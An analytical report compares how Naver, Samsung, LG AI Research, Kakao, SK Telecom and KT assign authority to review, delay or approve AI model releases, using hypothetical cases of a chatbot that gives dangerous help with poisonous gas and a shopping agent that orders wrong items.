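LG is clearer about who judges legal risks in its training data. A software agent called EXAONE Nexus traces where a dataset came from, and LG AI Research writes that human lawyers keep "final judgment authority" over the legal risks. That doesn't necessarily let the lawyers stop a release, but a team with doubts about copyright knows who makes the final judgement. LG has not published a similar role for dangerous abilities.

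### Kakao and the last Thursday of the month

Kakao's AI Safety group would receive the finding (stated). Kim Kyung-hoon led the group in July 2026, according to Lee. The group would give its opinion, the ERM Committee would review the results, and the launch would wait for management's approval (stated). Kakao has no published rule against releasing a dangerous model, so management could approve the model against AI Safety's advice (implied).

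The committee's review should cover the proposed filter as well as the danger, because Kakao describes its three levels as a way to check whether evaluation results and countermeasures are appropriate. AI Safety could therefore argue that a filter due in two weeks is not yet a countermeasure.

However, the committee might not meet in time. Its regular meeting is on the last Thursday of each month, and only one Thursday falls between the finding and the launch. The chance that this is the last Thursday of a month is about 23% (12 weeks out of 52). Otherwise, the committee would need a special meeting or a written procedure, or the launch would have to move.

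Kakao's *ESG Report 2024* describes a faster way to inform the committee. Leaders of teams connected with Kakao's risk management division assess risks every week and report them to the committee. The report describes this process for user protection and doesn't mention AI models, but team leaders could reasonably report a chatbot that helps with poisonous gas the same way, and the committee would then know about the danger before launch. The report doesn't specify whether the committee could act between meetings.

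### SK Telecom and KT

SK Telecom's red team would report the danger to the business team and could require the filter (stated). Public documents don't state whether the filter must be ready before launch or who would make the decision if the business team refused. The chief privacy officer oversees AI governance, so he could presumably overrule the reviewers (implied).

Under KT's procedure before March 2026, its Responsible AI Center would receive the finding (implied). KT's written rule was to postpone a release when the risk was high and misuse was likely. The chatbot meets both conditions because the danger comes from misuse and the tester needed only about 20 attempts, whereas the mixed-up call summaries did not clearly meet the second. KT would therefore have to delay the launch until the chatbot was "sufficiently safe" (stated).

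The Deployment Safety Board would probably decide when that was and could, by implication, overrule the Center. Since KT changed its chief executive, it has been unclear whether either body still exists.

### The answers side by side

The sixth question in this table is who could overrule the safety staff. Kakao's answers come mainly from 2024 and KT's from before March 2026.

| Question | Naver | Samsung | LG AI Research | Kakao | SK Telecom | KT |
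|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What triggers a review? | **Stated:** planning an AI service | **Stated:** every AI model | **Stated:** every project | **Stated:** a new service or update | **Stated:** registering a project | **Stated:** deployment |
| 2. Who assesses the risk? | **Implied:** service team and Center | **Stated:** evaluation team | **Stated:** project team and red teams | **Stated:** AI Safety and other reviewers | **Stated:** business team, then reviewers | **Stated:** product team and red team |
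| 3. Who decides? | **Implied:** board | **Implied:** chief executive | **Implied:** executives' committee | **Stated:** management | Not stated | **Implied:** Deployment Safety Board |
| 4. Does the launch wait for approval? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | **Stated:** yes | Not stated | **Implied:** yes |
| 5. Is there a stop rule? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | **Stated:** yes |
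| 6. Who can overrule the safety staff, and does that leave a record? | **Implied:** CRO or board; record not stated | **Implied:** chief executive; record not stated | **Implied:** executives' committee; record not stated | **Implied:** management; record not stated | **Implied:** privacy officer; record not stated | **Implied:** Deployment Safety Board; record not stated |
| 7. Whom do the safety staff report to? | **Stated:** CRO | **Implied:** management | **Implied:** the laboratory's executives | **Stated:** AI services unit | **Stated:** privacy officer | **Stated:** technology group |
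| **Number of stated answers** | **2** | **2** | **2** | **5** | **3** | **4** |

The six companies state 18 of the 42 answers, imply 14 and leave 10 unstated. Fifteen of the stated answers concern what starts a review, who does the testing and whom the safety staff report to. The other three concern the decision itself. Kakao names its decision-maker and makes the launch wait, and KT has a stop rule. None of the six companies states who may overrule its safety staff.

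Three of these marks were close calls. Naver and LG AI Research each name a final decision-maker on AI safety or ethics, which could count as a stated answer to the third question, but neither connects that body to releases, so both answers are marked as implied. KT's rule would delay the launch but doesn't specify whose approval would end the delay, so its answer to the fourth question is also marked as implied.

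If Naver added the matrix from ASF Beta back into its current structure, it would have a stop rule, and its number of stated answers would rise from two to three. Its answer on waiting for approval would move from "not stated" to "implied". Those two changes would matter more to the people in this dispute than a higher total.

The totals measure how much each company has published, which can differ greatly from how safely it works. Kakao leads partly because its group publishes a detailed yearly report on technology ethics, while most of what outsiders know about SK Telecom's portal comes from two news articles. Naver or Samsung may have an internal launch manual that requires a safety sign-off, and either would have ordinary commercial reasons not to publish it.

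The companies may also be less strict in practice than their published rules. Kakao's executives could approve a model without reading AI Safety's opinion, and KT may never have postponed anything under its rule. The invented case starts with testers who find the danger and report it accurately, which a real company can't count on.

### What each body could do about the launch

The four grades of power give this result for the poisonous-gas case:

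| Grade | Bodies |
|---|---|
| **Informs** | Samsung's AI Governance Council; LG's AI Ethics Working Group and AI Safety Task Force; Kakao's group ethics subcommittee |
| **Advises** | Naver's AI Safety Center and risk management working group; Samsung's evaluation team; LG's AI Ethics Office; Kakao's AI Safety group and ERM Committee; SK Telecom's governance team and red team; KT's Responsible AI Center |
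| **Delays** | KT's Deployment Safety Board |
| **Decides** | Naver's board; Samsung's AI Strategy Committee; LG's AI Ethics Committee; Kakao's management |

At all six companies, the highest grade that specialist safety staff hold is "advises". If a company's grade depends on the people who understand the danger best, all six get the same grade.

Most of the deciding bodies are made up of executives who are also responsible for the company's results. Naver's board is the exception, but like the committees at Samsung and LG, it decides only the cases that reach it. Of the four, only Kakao's management would have to consider this launch under the published procedure.

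SK Telecom's reviewers come closest to a higher grade because they can require improvements. There is also a reasonable case for grading Naver's Center higher, since service teams must follow its guidance, but it stays in the lower grade because ASF 2.0 doesn't put a launch on hold when a team disagrees.

Samsung's evaluation team barely qualifies for the "advises" grade. Every model has to go through its tests, which is more than informing, but the team sends its reports to the developers and doesn't have to include a view on the launch. Kakao's ERM Committee might belong under "delays", but Kakao's documents don't make clear whether a model needs the committee's agreement.

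KT's board could belong in either of the top two grades. It goes in the lower one because KT hasn't disclosed whether the chief executive could lift a hold the board imposed.

### A shopping agent that buys the wrong item

Now suppose the product is a shopping agent that finds and orders goods for the user. In a trial of 2,000 orders, it buys the wrong item ten times. The service team again wants to launch on time and fix the fault afterwards.

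This time the plan is fairly sensible, and the published procedures handle it well. Naver already has its own shopping agent. Under ASF 2.0, such an agent would probably be a general-domain service with a narrow scope, so Naver would set basic safeguards, such as asking the user to confirm each order, and improve the agent after launch. KT's rule allows a low-risk system to be released with monitoring. LG could give the repair a deadline in a later project phase, and SK Telecom's checks continue while a service is running. Kakao's management could approve the agent with a plan for refunds.

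Samsung has a second committee that might take the case. Samsung's *Customer Safety & Quality* describes the Quality Innovation Committee, created in 2024, as the company's highest decision-making body on quality. A phone that orders the wrong shoes has a quality problem in the ordinary sense, so a product manager would at least recognise it as a matter for this committee.

These procedures suit wrong orders because the errors are common enough to measure and customers report them. At 10,000 orders a day, the agent would send out about 50 wrong items, and most buyers would notice and could get their money back. An ordinary trial can miss a severe fault because the fault is too rare. If a chatbot gave dangerous help once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 2,000 conversations would have about a 2% chance of showing it. At a million conversations a day, the chatbot would give dangerous help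 about ten times a day.

Kakao says that once a service has launched, the company checks customer enquiries for possible risks every two hours as part of its system for protecting users. It judges how serious a risk is by the number of users affected and by whether the media have reported it. Customer service passes complicated problems to the team that plans or develops the service.

This would work well for the shopping agent. Complaints about wrong items would soon show up in the checks, and the service team is the right group to correct the agent. It would work badly for the chatbot, because someone who wanted help with poisonous gas has no reason to complain about getting it. The number of users affected might be one, and the first media report might come after an attack. The problem could also go to the service team, which had wanted to launch.

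A shopping fault could also be severe if the agent sometimes replaced one medicine with another. The error rate might still be one in 200, but a refund would no longer make up for the harm. Under Naver's risk taxonomy, the fault would become a risk to users' life and physical safety rather than to their economic value. The service team's plan to launch first would be as hard to defend as it was for the chatbot, and Naver's Center would again have no published power to stop the launch.
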